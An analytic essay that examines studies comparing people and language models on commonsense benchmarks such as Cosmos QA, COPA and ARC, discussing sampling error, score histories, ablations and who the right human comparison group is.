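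To illustrate the formula, Miller assumes that the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The table applies these values to several designs.

| Design | Questions per benchmark | Answers per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire of 2023 | 2 | 49 | 20.8 points |
| Questionnaire of 2024 | 2 | 81 | 20.7 points |
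| Two questions, unlimited participants | 2 | unlimited | 20.4 points |
| Each model | 30 | 1 | 9.1 points |
| 81 people sharing the models' 30 questions | 30 | 5.4 | 6.2 points |

Raising the number of participants from 49 to 81 thus barely improved the precision of the score for a single benchmark. Real questions probably vary less in difficulty than in Miller's example, since their writers meant most of them to be easy for people. But even if the share of people who answer correctly typically varied by only 15 percentage points from question to question, the standard error with two questions would still be about 11 points.

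The study could have given each participant two random questions from the 30 that the models answered, instead of giving everyone the same two (last row of the table). The questionnaire would have been just as long, and the human scores would have been about three times as precise.

It would also have allowed a paired comparison, in which both sides answer the same questions and the researcher analyses the difference on each one. If people and models tend to find the same questions hard, much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out. In Miller's example, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

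Unequal question sets are a common problem, and Declerck and colleagues also criticise them in SuperGLUE. Krause and Stolzenburg say that the 20 questionnaire questions are less representative than the full set.

Their 2023 study includes one comparison of people and ChatGPT on the same questions. Krause reports that ChatGPT got 90% of the 20 questionnaire questions right, against 73.7% for people. ChatGPT scored only 74.7% on 300 questions from the same ten benchmarks, so the questionnaire's questions were easier for it than the larger set. This could easily be luck, because a model that is right 74.7% of the time gets at least 18 of 20 questions right about 9% of the time. But it affects the 2024 comparison, which puts people's 69% on 20 questions next to GPT-3.5's 74% on 300. If the second questionnaire reused the first one's questions, as seems likely, the gap on the same questions was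 about 21 points instead of 5.

It would also weaken the finding on ARC. GPT-3.5 missed only two of the 20 questions, and one of these was a COPA question that it declined to answer, so it missed at most one of the two ARC questions that people saw. Either it got both right and did better than people on them, or its whole disadvantage on ARC comes from one question.

The overall result for Llama 3 is more reliable. By Miller's formula, a human average over 20 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a model would need to lead by roughly 13 points to rule out chance. Llama 3 led the participants by 20 points. GPT-3.5 led by 5 and Gemma by 3, which is too little to show that either was better.

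The participants' backgrounds also matter. A student in Germany or India may find an abbreviation or cultural reference in Cosmos QA's blog stories harder to understand than an American blog reader would. Krause and Stolzenburg saw no language barrier, given the participants' stated level of English, but the participants rated 18% of the questions as poorly or very poorly comprehensible. They gave the lowest ratings to the questions from Social IQa, one of the benchmarks on which they scored worst. Some of the human errors may therefore reflect unclear wording rather than a lack of common sense.

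### Where the models went wrong

Krause and Stolzenburg read the models' wrong answers and describe seven kinds of difficulty. Krause's summary of the 2023 study lists six, and the 2024 paper adds semantic relations and extends the medical category to science.

GPT-3.5 sometimes asked for more information instead of choosing an answer. In one COPA question, a family searched the neighborhood, and the model had to choose whether the more likely cause was that their dog ran away or that expensive jewelry was missing from their home. GPT-3.5 replied that both were equally plausible and that it could not decide. It did this on ten of the 30 COPA questions, whose opening statements were only five to nine words long. Llama 3 did it once.

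GPT-3.5 and Gemma had trouble with comparative reasoning, where several answers are plausible but one is more plausible than the rest. In one Social IQa question, Sasha is throwing a party in a new condo, and the task is to choose what Sasha needs to do first. GPT-3.5 chose turning the music on, but the gold answer was buying food.

**Subjective reasoning.** In another Social IQa question, Alex's powers are weak, so Alex uses Bailey's stronger ones. The gold answer is that Bailey would feel good about this, but GPT-3.5 answered "upset" and explained that Bailey might feel exploited. Krause and Stolzenburg think such answers depend more on the answerer's personality than on common sense.

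**Slang and abbreviations.** GPT-3.5 and Gemma stumbled over "subs" for subscribers and "yrs" for years in Cosmos QA.

One question about social situations describes Kai, who visits from out of state and brings gifts for Quinn's family. Asked what Kai will want to do next, GPT-3.5 chose the answer that he needed to leave his hometown, which he must have done already. The answer marked correct was to watch the gifts being opened.

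GPT-3.5 and Gemma scored only 60% on the medical benchmark MedMCQA, whose questions use terms such as "styloglossus", a tongue muscle. Krause and Stolzenburg group this result with the models' 70% on ARC, a science benchmark.

All three models did worst on CommonsenseQA, whose answer options have the same relation to a starting concept. The researchers take this as a sign that semantic relations are hard for LLMs.

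The list is a useful description of what can go wrong, but it gives a count only for missing context. The only evidence for the semantic relations category is the low score on CommonsenseQA. That benchmark also has more answer options than the others, and people did badly on it too.

Several categories also reflect weaknesses in the questions. It is reasonable to say that both the dog and the jewelry could explain the search, and many people would agree with GPT-3.5 that Bailey might be upset. In 2023, Krause and Stolzenburg judged that 12 of ChatGPT's 78 wrong answers were very likely correct too. Counting these as correct would raise its overall score from 73% to 77%.

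The treatment of refusals matters even more on COPA. GPT-3.5 answered 20 of the 30 questions and got 19 right (95%), but its official score is 63% because the ten refusals count as mistakes. The 2023 study's conclusion that people far outperform ChatGPT at judging causes and effects is based on this score. On the questions it answered, ChatGPT was about as accurate as the participants, who scored 90% on their two questions.

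Krause and Stolzenburg also point out that some questions test knowledge of particular facts. To reject the statement that a couple went to the movie theatre to watch *Prison Break*, one has to know that *Prison Break* is a television series.

### The two hypotheses

Krause and Stolzenburg tested the hypotheses that LLMs can answer commonsense questions at close to human level and that they can give good explanations of their answers that people understand. Both hypotheses reflect their wider view that a program does not need explicit rules or a knowledge base for common sense, but that is a separate question.

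The researchers conclude that the first hypothesis, that the models perform near human level, is true and that the models even outperform people. Llama 3's overall scores support this, at least compared with the young, mostly student group they tested. GPT-3.5 and Gemma have averages within 5 points of people's, so "near human level" is a fair description. However, the hypothesis is easy to satisfy because the researchers do not say how far below people a model could score and still count as near human level. The results on single benchmarks add little evidence either way, since a human score based on two questions could be far from people's true accuracy.

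The evidence for the second hypothesis comes from the participants' ratings of GPT-3.5's explanations. They rated 66% of the explanations good or excellent and 86% at least fair. Nobody had told them that GPT-3.5 wrote all 20, and on average they guessed that an AI had written 13. Their most common suggestion was to also explain why the other options were wrong. Participants who found a question clear also tended to rate its explanation highly (correlation 0.64).

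These ratings measure how convincing readers find an explanation, not whether it is correct. GPT-3.5's explanations averaged 38 words whether the answer was right or wrong. On MedMCQA, Krause and Stolzenburg found all of its explanations plausible and detailed, although 40% of the answers were wrong. A reader without medical knowledge could not have told the right answers from the wrong ones, and the questionnaire left out the medical questions.

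The ratings also cannot show whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. This matters because Krause and Stolzenburg present the explanations as a simple way to make AI decisions easier to understand. They acknowledge that the quality of an explanation is subjective and that they examined only 20 explanations.

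## Do models beat people at reading between the lines in Cosmos QA?

The best models probably beat a typical person on Cosmos QA, but not the 94.0% human score that Huang and colleagues reported. The highest full-test score in the papers below is 91.8%, from a 2021 model called UNICORN. Krause and Stolzenburg's human score of about 55% is weak evidence that models are far stronger than people, because it comes from two questions and has several possible explanations besides a poor understanding of stories.

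### Why did people score 55% in one test and 94% in the other?

Part of the 39-point gap exists because only the higher score is a majority vote. Voting accounts for roughly 10 points if the workers' mistakes were independent.

The choice of questions could account for the rest. Huang and colleagues' voters disagreed with the gold answer on 6% of their questions. If one of the two questionnaire questions was like this, and people did no better than guess on it (25%) while 85% got the other one right, the average would be 55%. The chance that two random questions include at least one that the voters would miss is about 12% (1 − 0.94²). But the questionnaire covered ten benchmarks, and Cosmos QA stands out because it had the largest gap between Llama 3 and people. If the other benchmarks have the same share of such questions, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the ten pairs contains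 one (1 − 0.94²⁰).

The 49 participants in the 2023 questionnaire scored 57% on Cosmos QA, but they probably answered the same two questions. The agreement between the two groups suggests that the low score comes from the questions or from something the groups had in common, not from a few careless participants.

The questionnaire may also have used weaker questions than the original human test. Huang and colleagues took theirs from the test set, which their best question writers wrote. The gold answers for that set are not public (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*), so Krause and Stolzenburg probably used training or development questions. Two of the Cosmos QA questions that models had trouble with in their study are numbered 5748 and 6599. The development set has only 3,000 questions, so these two are probably from the training set, which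 includes questions by less skilled writers.

Language and culture are harder to assess. Huang and colleagues accepted question writers only from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, a background that few of the questionnaire's participants shared. One passage in the benchmark is about an injured player who will miss a game with the New York Jets, an American football team. Another mentions "the evil MSM", short for mainstream media. Weak English would have lowered scores on all ten benchmarks, so unfamiliar slang and references better explain a low score on Cosmos QA in particular. Krause and Stolzenburg asked participants for their level of English, so comparing scores by level could help check this.

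"None of the above" may cause mistakes too. It is an option in about 72% of Cosmos QA questions but the correct answer in only 9% of those. Someone who finds every other option slightly wrong may choose it too often, and someone who has learned to ignore it will miss the cases where it is correct. Huang and colleagues give no separate human score for questions where it is correct. They examined 100 errors made by their best program, and 14 were on such questions. That implies that the program missed about half of them and 30% of the others, although 14 errors are too few for a precise estimate.

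Questions with several good answers seem to be less of a problem. Huang and colleagues had GPT-2 write its own answers and counted an answer as correct only if all three judges accepted it. More than 84% of the accepted answers meant the same as the gold answer. If many questions had several good answers, more of the accepted answers should have differed from the gold answer.

Confirming any of these explanations would require the two questions and the individual answers. Still, the 55% is a poor guide to how well people understand everyday stories. An individual worker like those in the original test would probably score between 83% (if workers' mistakes were independent) and 94% (if they all made the same ones).

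### How have model scores changed since 2019?

In 2019, a program that chose the option sharing the most words with the passage scored 24.9%, no better than guessing. Neural networks designed for reading comprehension and trained on Cosmos QA scored between 44.4% and 48.2%. OpenAI's first GPT model and BERT, which were trained on large amounts of ordinary text before being fine-tuned on Cosmos QA, scored 54.4% and 67.1%. Huang and colleagues added layers to BERT that compare the passage, question and answer with one another. This system scored 68.4%, which they compared with the human score of 94%. Plain BERT scored slightly higher, 68.9%, when they first trained it on SWAG, a benchmark that asks what happens next in a scene.

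The 2019 system's mistakes often looked like a lack of common sense. In one passage, a mother with no family or friends to help finds a daycare centre for her baby. Asked what would happen if she had not found one, the system answered that she would leave the baby alone at home. The gold answer was that she would look for a babysitter. Huang and colleagues classed a third of the errors they examined as answers that conflict with human common sense, and another 30% as failures to combine information from several sentences.

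Larger models closed most of the gap within two years. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) list fine-tuned scores of 83.5% for RoBERTa and 85.4% for ALBERT, two successors to BERT, and 90.3% for T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. They built UNICORN by training T5-11B on six commonsense benchmarks together and then on Cosmos QA alone, which raised the score to 91.8%.

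UNICORN scores 2.2 points below the human vote, which is within the vote's margin of error, so it is unclear which is better. UNICORN probably beats the average individual worker, unless the workers made almost all their mistakes on the same questions. However, it had trained on Cosmos QA and five other benchmarks, while the workers had no comparable practice.

Ye and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning, giving each one five solved examples and having it answer by letter. They scored each model on 5,000 questions from the training and development sets and averaged the results over three prompt wordings. Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 91.5%, and the larger Qwen-72B scored higher.

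| System | Source year | Preparation | Questions scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reading network without pretraining | 2019 | Trained on Cosmos QA | 7,000 test | 48.2% |
| BERT | 2019 | Fine-tuned | 7,000 test | 67.1% |
| BERT with added layers | 2019 | Fine-tuned | 7,000 test | 68.4% |
| RoBERTa | 2021 | Fine-tuned | 7,000 test | 83.5% |
| T5-11B | 2021 | Fine-tuned | 7,000 test | 90.3% |
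| UNICORN | 2021 | Fine-tuned, plus five other benchmarks | 7,000 test | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2024 | Five examples | 5,000 training and development | 77.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | Five examples | 5,000 training and development | 85.3% |
| Qwen-14B | 2024 | Five examples | 5,000 training and development | 91.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | No examples | 30 | 100% |
| People, vote of three | 2019 | None | 200 test | 94.0% |

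The 2024 scores are not full-test scores, and the questions differed slightly. Ye and colleagues added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to every question, for six options in total. Neither addition was ever the gold answer, so a question whose original answer was "None of the above" would have had two equally good answers with only one marked correct. This hardly affected the results, because Qwen-14B chose the added version on only 0.7% of questions. More seriously, the training and development questions are public with their answers, so the models may have seen them before.

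Low scores in this format do not always mean poor reading. MPT-7B scored 31.7% and Falcon-7B 25.0%, while Gemma, which has a similar number of parameters, scored 85.3%. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) found that models differ greatly in how well they connect an option with its letter. A model would get Falcon's 25.0% if it understood nothing, or if it understood every story but could not express its choice as a letter.

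Gemma also did better in the larger sample. Krause and Stolzenburg's version got 20 of 30 Cosmos QA questions right, or 67%. A model with a true accuracy of 85.3% would score that low less than 1% of the time, so the difference probably comes from the set-up. Krause and Stolzenburg gave no examples and used Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma. Ye and colleagues found that examples raised Llama 2 70B's average over five benchmarks from 63.6% to 72.2%. They also found that Llama 2's instruction-tuned versions did worse than the originals when questions were in chat format.

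Researchers still use Cosmos QA, sometimes for purposes other than measuring accuracy. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) studied whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, can indicate when its answers are uncertain. For each question, their program lists enough options to include the right answer about 90% of the time. When the program used Qwen3-8B's own probabilities, the list averaged 1.56 options.

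List length gives a rough estimate of accuracy, because Ye and colleagues used the same method on the same benchmark. Their lists averaged 1.58 options for Llama 2 13B, which was right 77% of the time, and 1.00 for Qwen-14B, which was right 91.5% of the time. By that comparison, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was probably near 77%. The estimate is loose because list length also depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

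Training on the benchmark's own questions still helped in 2026. Xin and colleagues trained a small classifier on Qwen3-8B's internal activations for 4,000 Cosmos QA questions, and the lists shrank to 1.25 options. The classifier may have extracted knowledge that is in the model but missing from its answers, or it may have learned the question writers' habits.

Qwen3-8B is far from the strongest model of 2026, so its result is weak evidence of how well the best models can do. Llama 3's perfect score on 30 questions in 2024 is consistent with any true accuracy above about 89%. A larger or newer model could well pass 94% on the full test. But people's votes disagree with the answer key on some questions, so a model that scored above 94% would not necessarily understand stories better than a careful group of readers.

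### How much of the test depends on reading the story?

Huang and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment in which they removed parts of the question to see how much BERT's score fell.

| What BERT received | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Story, question and options | 67.1% |
| Story and options | 64.5% |
| Question and options | 55.9% |
| Options only | 40.3% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

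BERT answered more than half the questions correctly without the story. It also beat the 2019 reading networks that were given the story but had not been pretrained on large amounts of other text, the best of which scored 48.2%. BERT scored 42 points above chance with the story and 31 points above chance without it.

The question about the writer who needs help getting dressed every morning is an example. A person could pick the physical disability without reading the passage. Other questions depend on the story. In one passage, the writer has a headache after chatting with friends until about seven in the morning. The question is what might have happened without the chat, and the correct answer is that she would not have woken up with a headache. From the question alone, it seems just as likely that she would have been lonely, which is part of the answer that Huang and colleagues' system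 chose.

BERT scored only 2.6 points lower without the question. Huang and colleagues explain that the questions follow a few common patterns, such as what happened before or what will happen next, so BERT could often roughly infer the question from the story and the answer options.

The 40.3% from options alone is more troubling, because it means correct and wrong answers differ in ways a program can learn. One difference is that "None of the above" is usually wrong. But a program that always avoided it and guessed among the other options would score only about 28%, so this explains little of the result. Lourie and colleagues note that Cosmos QA is the only one of their six benchmarks whose makers did not use adversarial filtering, which removes questions a program can easily predict. Some of the 40.3% may still reflect common sense, since the correct option often describes the more ordinary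 event. The ablation cannot separate this from habits in how the workers wrote true and false answers.

BERT's 55.9% is a lower limit on what a program can score without the passage. A stronger model might score higher because it knows more about what usually happens and might find more clues in the wording. With the passage, UNICORN scored 36 points higher than this, so it probably does use the passage, but how much is unclear without also testing UNICORN with the passage removed. A sensible comparison with people would also include people who see only the question and options. Huang and colleagues asked their checkers whether each question could be answered without the passage, but that measures the checkers' opinion, not how accurately they could answer.

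### Why might stories suit language models?

Models that learn by predicting text may be especially good at everyday stories, though this is a conjecture that neither Krause and Stolzenburg nor the benchmark papers tested. To predict how a story continues, a model has to learn which events tend to follow others and what people usually do or feel in a situation. Huang and colleagues asked their writers for questions about much the same things.

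People rarely write down what everybody knows, but Lourie and colleagues argue that common sense appears implicitly in text and that language models learn much of it that way. Few writers state that staying up all night causes headaches, for example, but many mention a late night and then a bad morning.

In the 2019 results, BERT scored about 20 points higher than the reading networks. Both were trained on Cosmos QA, but BERT had also learned from a large body of other text. This is some evidence that learning from text helps with stories, although BERT also differed from the reading networks in size and design. The results don't show that it helps more with stories than with science.

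Two other features of Cosmos QA may also help models. Its passages supply most of the particular facts needed to answer, whereas a science question without a passage relies on what the model learned in training. The passages are also excerpts from public blog entries, so a model's training text may have included the sentences that follow an excerpt, and those sentences may state what the excerpt only implies.

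Ye and colleagues' results give no strong evidence for or against the conjecture. All 11 models with 6 to 14 billion parameters scored higher on Cosmos QA than on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Gemma, for instance, scored 85.3% on Cosmos QA and 62.2% on MMLU. This fits the conjecture, but many people would also find law and computer science exams harder than blog stories. The same models scored lower on HellaSwag than on Cosmos QA, although HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday event, should suit them for the same reasons. That does not count strongly against the conjecture, because HellaSwag's makers filtered out questions that programs found easy.

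There may be no pattern to explain, since the contrast between stories and science in Krause and Stolzenburg's study came mostly from the human scores. A proper test would give the same people and models many questions of both kinds. Researchers could also train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes personal stories, and compare their scores on Cosmos QA.

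## Do models lag behind people on ARC's science questions?

The best models probably do not lag behind typical people on ARC. GPT-4 got 96.3% of the Challenge Set's test questions right in 2023, and several small models released in 2025 score about 95%. GPT-3.5 scored 85% on the same test, well above the 70% that Krause and Stolzenburg measured for it on 30 questions, so its apparent weakness in science is doubtful too. ARC has no sound human score, so it is unclear how far ahead the best models are, or whether mid-range models do better or worse than people.

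### What did the filter select?

Clark and colleagues put a question in the Challenge Set only if their search program and their word-association program both got it wrong. The barometer question is therefore in the Easy Set, and the question about a mineral's luster is in the Challenge Set.

This sorting is a poor guide to what people find hard. The barometer question counts as easy, but someone who has never heard of a barometer can only guess. In one Challenge question, a student's bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one, and the correct explanation is that the smooth road has less friction. Both programs got it wrong, but most people who have ridden a bicycle and know the word "friction" could probably answer it.

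The filter also depends on the text that the programs searched, which was 280 gigabytes from the web. The search program scored 74.5% on the Easy Set's test questions and 1.0% on the Challenge Set's, where it got partial credit for a few ties. When Clark and colleagues ran the same program on a different collection, 14 million sentences about science, its Challenge score rose to 20.3%, not far below chance. Luck also affects which questions pass the filter, since two programs that guessed at random would both miss a four-option question 56% of the time (0.75²).

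### How have scores on the Challenge Set changed?

In 2018, Clark and colleagues ran seven question-answering systems on the 1,172 test questions of the Challenge Set. The scores ranged from 20.3% to 27.1%. Guessing gives 25.0%, with a 95% interval of ± 2.5 points, so no system was significantly better than chance. The same systems scored between 36% and 63% on the Easy Set.

The Allen Institute's own system, Aristo, improved quickly once it included language models. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) describes Aristo as a combination of eight programs, with versions of BERT and RoBERTa contributing most to its performance. The researchers trained these models on reading tests and science questions and gave them relevant sentences from a text search. Aristo scored 91.6% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade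 science exam, compared with 59.3% for the best system of 2016. ARC was harder. On 1,151 development questions from ARC and the New York exams, the RoBERTa component missed 248, which implies an accuracy of about 78%.

GPT-3 did much worse in 2020 because nobody had fine-tuned it on science questions. Brown and colleagues report 51.4% on the Challenge Set with no solved examples, 53.2% with one and 51.5% with several. UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned model, scored 27 points higher.

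Three years later, fine-tuning was no longer necessary. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-3.5 scored 85.2% and GPT-4 scored 96.3%, each with 25 solved examples in the prompt. The best earlier result, from a system that may have been trained specifically for the benchmark, was 86.5%. At 96.3%, GPT-4 missed about 43 of the 1,172 questions.

Some of the 34-point gap between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 probably comes from the test format. Brown and colleagues used cloze scoring, whereas OpenAI showed the models all the options and asked for a letter. In Borchmann's tests, the same change raised Llama 2 70B's score by about 22 points.

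| Source year | System | Test conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Best of seven early systems | Trained on other data | 27.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | A few solved examples | 51.5% |
| 2020 | UnifiedQA | Fine-tuned | about 78.5% |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 25 solved examples | 85.2% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 25 solved examples | 96.3% |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | All options shown | 91.3% |
| 2026 | Gemma 4 26B | No examples, 500 questions | 92.2% |
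| 2026 | Qwen3-8B | Answer only | 90.5% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-8B | Written reasoning first | 95.1% |
| 2026 | gpt-oss-20b | Answer only | 88.1% |
| 2026 | gpt-oss-20b | Written reasoning first | 95.4% |
| 2026 | GPT-5 nano | Answer only | 95.1% |
| 2026 | Minerva-7B | Answer only | 26.2% |

Most of the 2026 results in the table come from *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models on the Challenge Set. Six of them passed 90% when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. These are small or cheap models, and the largest models of 2026 are unlikely to do worse. The top scores are so close together that the differences could be chance (each has a 95% interval of a little over one point either way), so the test can no longer rank strong models.

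A low score in 2026 does not always mean that a model doesn't know the science. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results on 500 Challenge questions. Google's Gemma 4 26B scored 92.2% with no examples, but Qwen3-8B scored only 40.4%, less than half its score in tests by Sassella and colleagues. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, scored 27.4%, about the same as guessing. A model trained to reason probably knows some grade-school science, so it may have reached its output limit before answering, or written its answer in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. In Sassella and colleagues' tests, one Italian model went from 45.7% to 75.4% when it was prompted to reason and the scoring program accepted looser answer formats.

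The smallest models score near chance on the Challenge Set. *Arkios* (2026), which introduces a small English-Nepali model, lists published scores of 26% to 31% for three open models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters. The same models got 55% to 57% on the Easy Set, so the questions that two simple programs got wrong in 2018 are still much harder for small language models.

### Does GPT-3.5 lag behind people?

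Krause and Stolzenburg found that GPT-3.5 got 21 of 30 ARC questions right and that people did much better on the two they were asked. But GPT-3.5 scored 85.2% on the full Challenge Set, and at that accuracy it would get 21 or fewer of 30 questions right only about 3% of the time.

Krause and Stolzenburg do not specify whether their 30 questions came from the whole of ARC. If so, the gap is even harder to explain. The Easy Set makes up two thirds of ARC, and Bian, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* that ChatGPT got 94 of 100 Easy Set questions right without any solved examples. Combining this with the Challenge Set figure suggests an accuracy of about 91% on ARC as a whole. A model with that accuracy would score 70% or less on 30 questions about once in a thousand tries.

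Something other than bad luck was therefore probably involved, perhaps the wording of the prompt or the version of the model. The missing examples are a less likely cause, because ChatGPT had none on the Easy Set either. Refusals do not explain the discrepancy, since GPT-3.5 refused to choose only on COPA questions. Llama 3, by contrast, scored about the same on the 30 questions (93.3%) as on the full Challenge Set (91.3%).

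People scored somewhere between 70% and 93% on the two questionnaire questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy of 85% to 91% falls within that range, so there is no good evidence that it lags behind people on ARC. Gemma's 70% has not been similarly corrected here, and its 95% interval is 52% to 83%, so it may really lag behind people. Only models near chance, such as Minerva-7B, clearly lag, assuming that their scores reflect what they know. Whether models scoring between about 70% and 85% lag depends on the human score, which nobody has measured properly.

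ChatGPT did lag behind people in 2023 on another science benchmark, QASC, which has eight options per question and a published human score of 93%. Bian and colleagues gave ChatGPT 100 QASC questions, and it got 74% right. The 19-point gap is too large to be chance, though the people and ChatGPT answered different samples of questions. This result can't be extended to models as strong as GPT-4.

### What do ARC questions demand?

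Boratko and colleagues had annotators label 192 Challenge questions. Of these, 78 mainly required basic facts and 39 mainly required knowledge of causes and processes. Only 6 mainly required calculation, and only 6 a model of the physical world, such as knowing what happens when cold air meets warm, moist air.

The annotators also chose among nine types of reasoning. A "question logic" question makes sense only with its options, as in "Which item below is not made from a material grown in nature?" "Linguistic matching" means finding a sentence that says the same thing as the correct option in other words. "Multihop" questions require combining at least two separate facts. The remaining types include comparisons, hypothetical situations and analogies.

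Annotators agreed unanimously on the main type of knowledge needed for 64 of the 192 questions, but on the main type of reasoning for only 27. This may be partly because the reasoning depends on which facts you start with. For example, one question asks how giant redwood trees change energy. If you know that trees change solar energy into chemical energy, you only have to match that fact to the right option. If you know only that plants do this, you also need the fact that trees are plants, and the question becomes multihop. It is therefore hard to check whether ARC measures reasoning, because how much reasoning a question takes depends on what the test taker knows.

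Boratko and colleagues also tested how much it helps to find the right facts. Their annotators could rewrite the search query for a question, for example to "metals are solid at room temperatures", and mark the relevant sentences. The researchers then gave 47 questions to DrQA, a program that answers questions by picking a phrase from a text. DrQA got 7 questions right (15%) with sentences from an automatic search and 27 right (57%) with the sentences that people had selected.

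The experiment suggests that 2018 programs failed on ARC largely because they could not find the relevant knowledge. The size of the gain is uncertain because, with only 47 questions, the interval around 57% is about ±14 points. The annotators could also see the options and check which one was correct, so their searches may have steered DrQA towards it. Even with good sentences, DrQA missed 20 of the questions.

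Aristo's mistakes a year later fit this account. Clark and colleagues examined 30 of them and found that in 17 cases none of the retrieved sentences supported the correct answer. One such question asked for a difference between an eagle and a pelican, and no sentence in Aristo's collection compared the two. Eight questions required understanding a situation they described, such as an experiment on garlic and fungus, and no search could supply that understanding. Aristo had good evidence and still chose wrongly in only four cases. Some mistakes came from missing a small step. Aristo retrieved several sentences stating that the Moon takes 27.3 days to go around the Earth, but it chose 365 days instead of 30 when asked for the approximate time.

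An LLM can answer questions without searching because it learned many facts in training, and this works well for school science. Bian and colleagues point out that textbooks often discuss scientific concepts but rarely mention that students dislike big exams. They asked ChatGPT what knowledge was necessary to answer 20 questions from each of 11 benchmarks, and human annotators compared its lists with the knowledge actually needed. For ARC, the lists included 95% of the necessary knowledge, and 65% of the listed items were relevant. For Social IQa, which asks about social situations, the figures were 65% and 41%. ChatGPT also answered a larger share of questions correctly on ARC's Easy Set (94%) than on Social IQa (62%).

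*Arkios* reports that its model beat three slightly older small models on ARC after training on less than a tenth as much text. The developers attribute part of this gain to training on educational web pages, which resemble ARC's questions, and do not present the gain as a sign of greater general ability.

These results count against the idea that language models are particularly weak at science. GPT-3.5 seemed strong on stories and weak on science in the 2024 study, but in the larger tests it did well on school science and worse on social situations. The comparison between ARC and Social IQa is imperfect because ARC's Easy Set contains only questions that at least one simple program could answer. Still, little evidence remains that GPT-3.5 is weak on science.

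### Can questions be easy for people and hard for machines?

If ARC mostly tests facts that textbooks state, a high score does not show that a model understands the everyday world. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made this argument before ARC existed, in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (2015). He points out that examiners write tests to separate stronger pupils from weaker ones, so they ask for technical terms and calculations, which are hard for people and easy for computers. They leave out what everyone knows, which is often what computers don't know.

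Davis cites an exam question that asks what to call the movement of soil by wind or water. A web search for the phrase returns dozens of pages with the answer, erosion. But in 2015 he knew of no program that could answer "Can you fold a watermelon?", and few people would bother to write down that you can't.

He proposed writing new multiple-choice questions by hand, in two sets. One would contain only things that a ten-year-old knows without being taught. The other would ask high-school students to connect formal science with ordinary experience, for instance by predicting what would go wrong in a chemistry experiment if a beaker had a hole in it. Among the topics he expected to be hard for programs were:

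- **Time.** A farmer who owned a dozen horses died more than 200 years ago. Are any of the horses still alive?
- **Combining facts.** George accidentally pours a little bleach into his milk. Can he safely drink the milk if he is careful not to swallow the bleach?
- **Sets of objects.** Someone shakes a tightly closed jar with a few peanuts in it. Where are the peanuts afterwards?
- **The human body.** Can you see your hand if you hold it behind your head?

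Davis wrote that he would not be very surprised if programs could solve questions like his about time within ten years, and he expected a few of his others to prove easy sooner.

Aristo's results in 2019 gave Davis some support. Clark and colleagues tested it on simple kinds of questions that it had not trained on. It scored 94% on questions containing "not" and 98% on questions that combined two conditions, such as which person is big and blue. But it scored only 6% when it had to count how many objects someone was holding after picking up and dropping things. This was below chance because Aristo usually chose "three", which was rarely right. Aristo had scored over 90% on an eighth-grade science exam, and any eighth-grader who did that could count to three. Clark and colleagues agreed with Davis that exams are only a partial test of machine intelligence. They also noted that Aristo could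 learn to pass their tests almost perfectly if trained on them.

His expectations about specific topics have held up less well, though the evidence is indirect because there seems to be no published test of recent models on his questions. ChatGPT still had trouble with time in 2023, when it scored 52% on MC-TACO, a test about the timing and duration of events, against 75.8% for people, according to Bian and colleagues. But models were already catching up on other tests. People score 95.7% on HellaSwag, whose makers had filtered out questions that programs found easy. OpenAI reports 85.5% for GPT-3.5 and 95.3% for GPT-4, nearly matching people.

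Davis's general point still holds, because it concerns what exams leave out, not any fixed list of questions. A model can do very well on ARC and still make mistakes that no pupil would make. Researchers can look for such mistakes only by writing new questions when models solve the old ones, as *Humanity's First Exam* did in 2026.

### Who is the right human comparison?

Examiners wrote ARC's questions for pupils who had just studied the topic. New York's exam provides a rough standard for these pupils, since the state counts an overall score of 65% as meeting its standards and a score above 85% as meeting them with distinction. Aristo's 91.6% would be a distinction, but Clark and colleagues call the comparison loose. Aristo answered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam, and laboratory work makes up about 40% of a pupil's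 score. A pupil who scores 85% overall may score higher or lower on the questions Aristo answered.

Pupils' results might be available for some ARC questions. The benchmark includes 211 questions from TIMSS, an international comparison of pupils' mathematics and science, and 49 from NAEP, its American national counterpart. Both test large samples of pupils. However, only 72 of these 260 questions are in the Challenge Set, so a human baseline of 85% on them would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±8 points.

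Adults are the better comparison for testing common sense, which is supposed to be what nearly everyone knows. They read better than an eight-year-old and have more experience of the world, but may have forgotten some school science. The questionnaire participants in the 2024 study were mostly university students, who probably remember more school science than the average adult. Many were also answering in a second language, which can lower a person's score even when they know the science. Models showed a similar effect when Sassella and colleagues translated the Challenge Set into Italian. Of their 16 models, 13 scored lower, and Ministral-3-8B fell from 94.2% to 68.0%.

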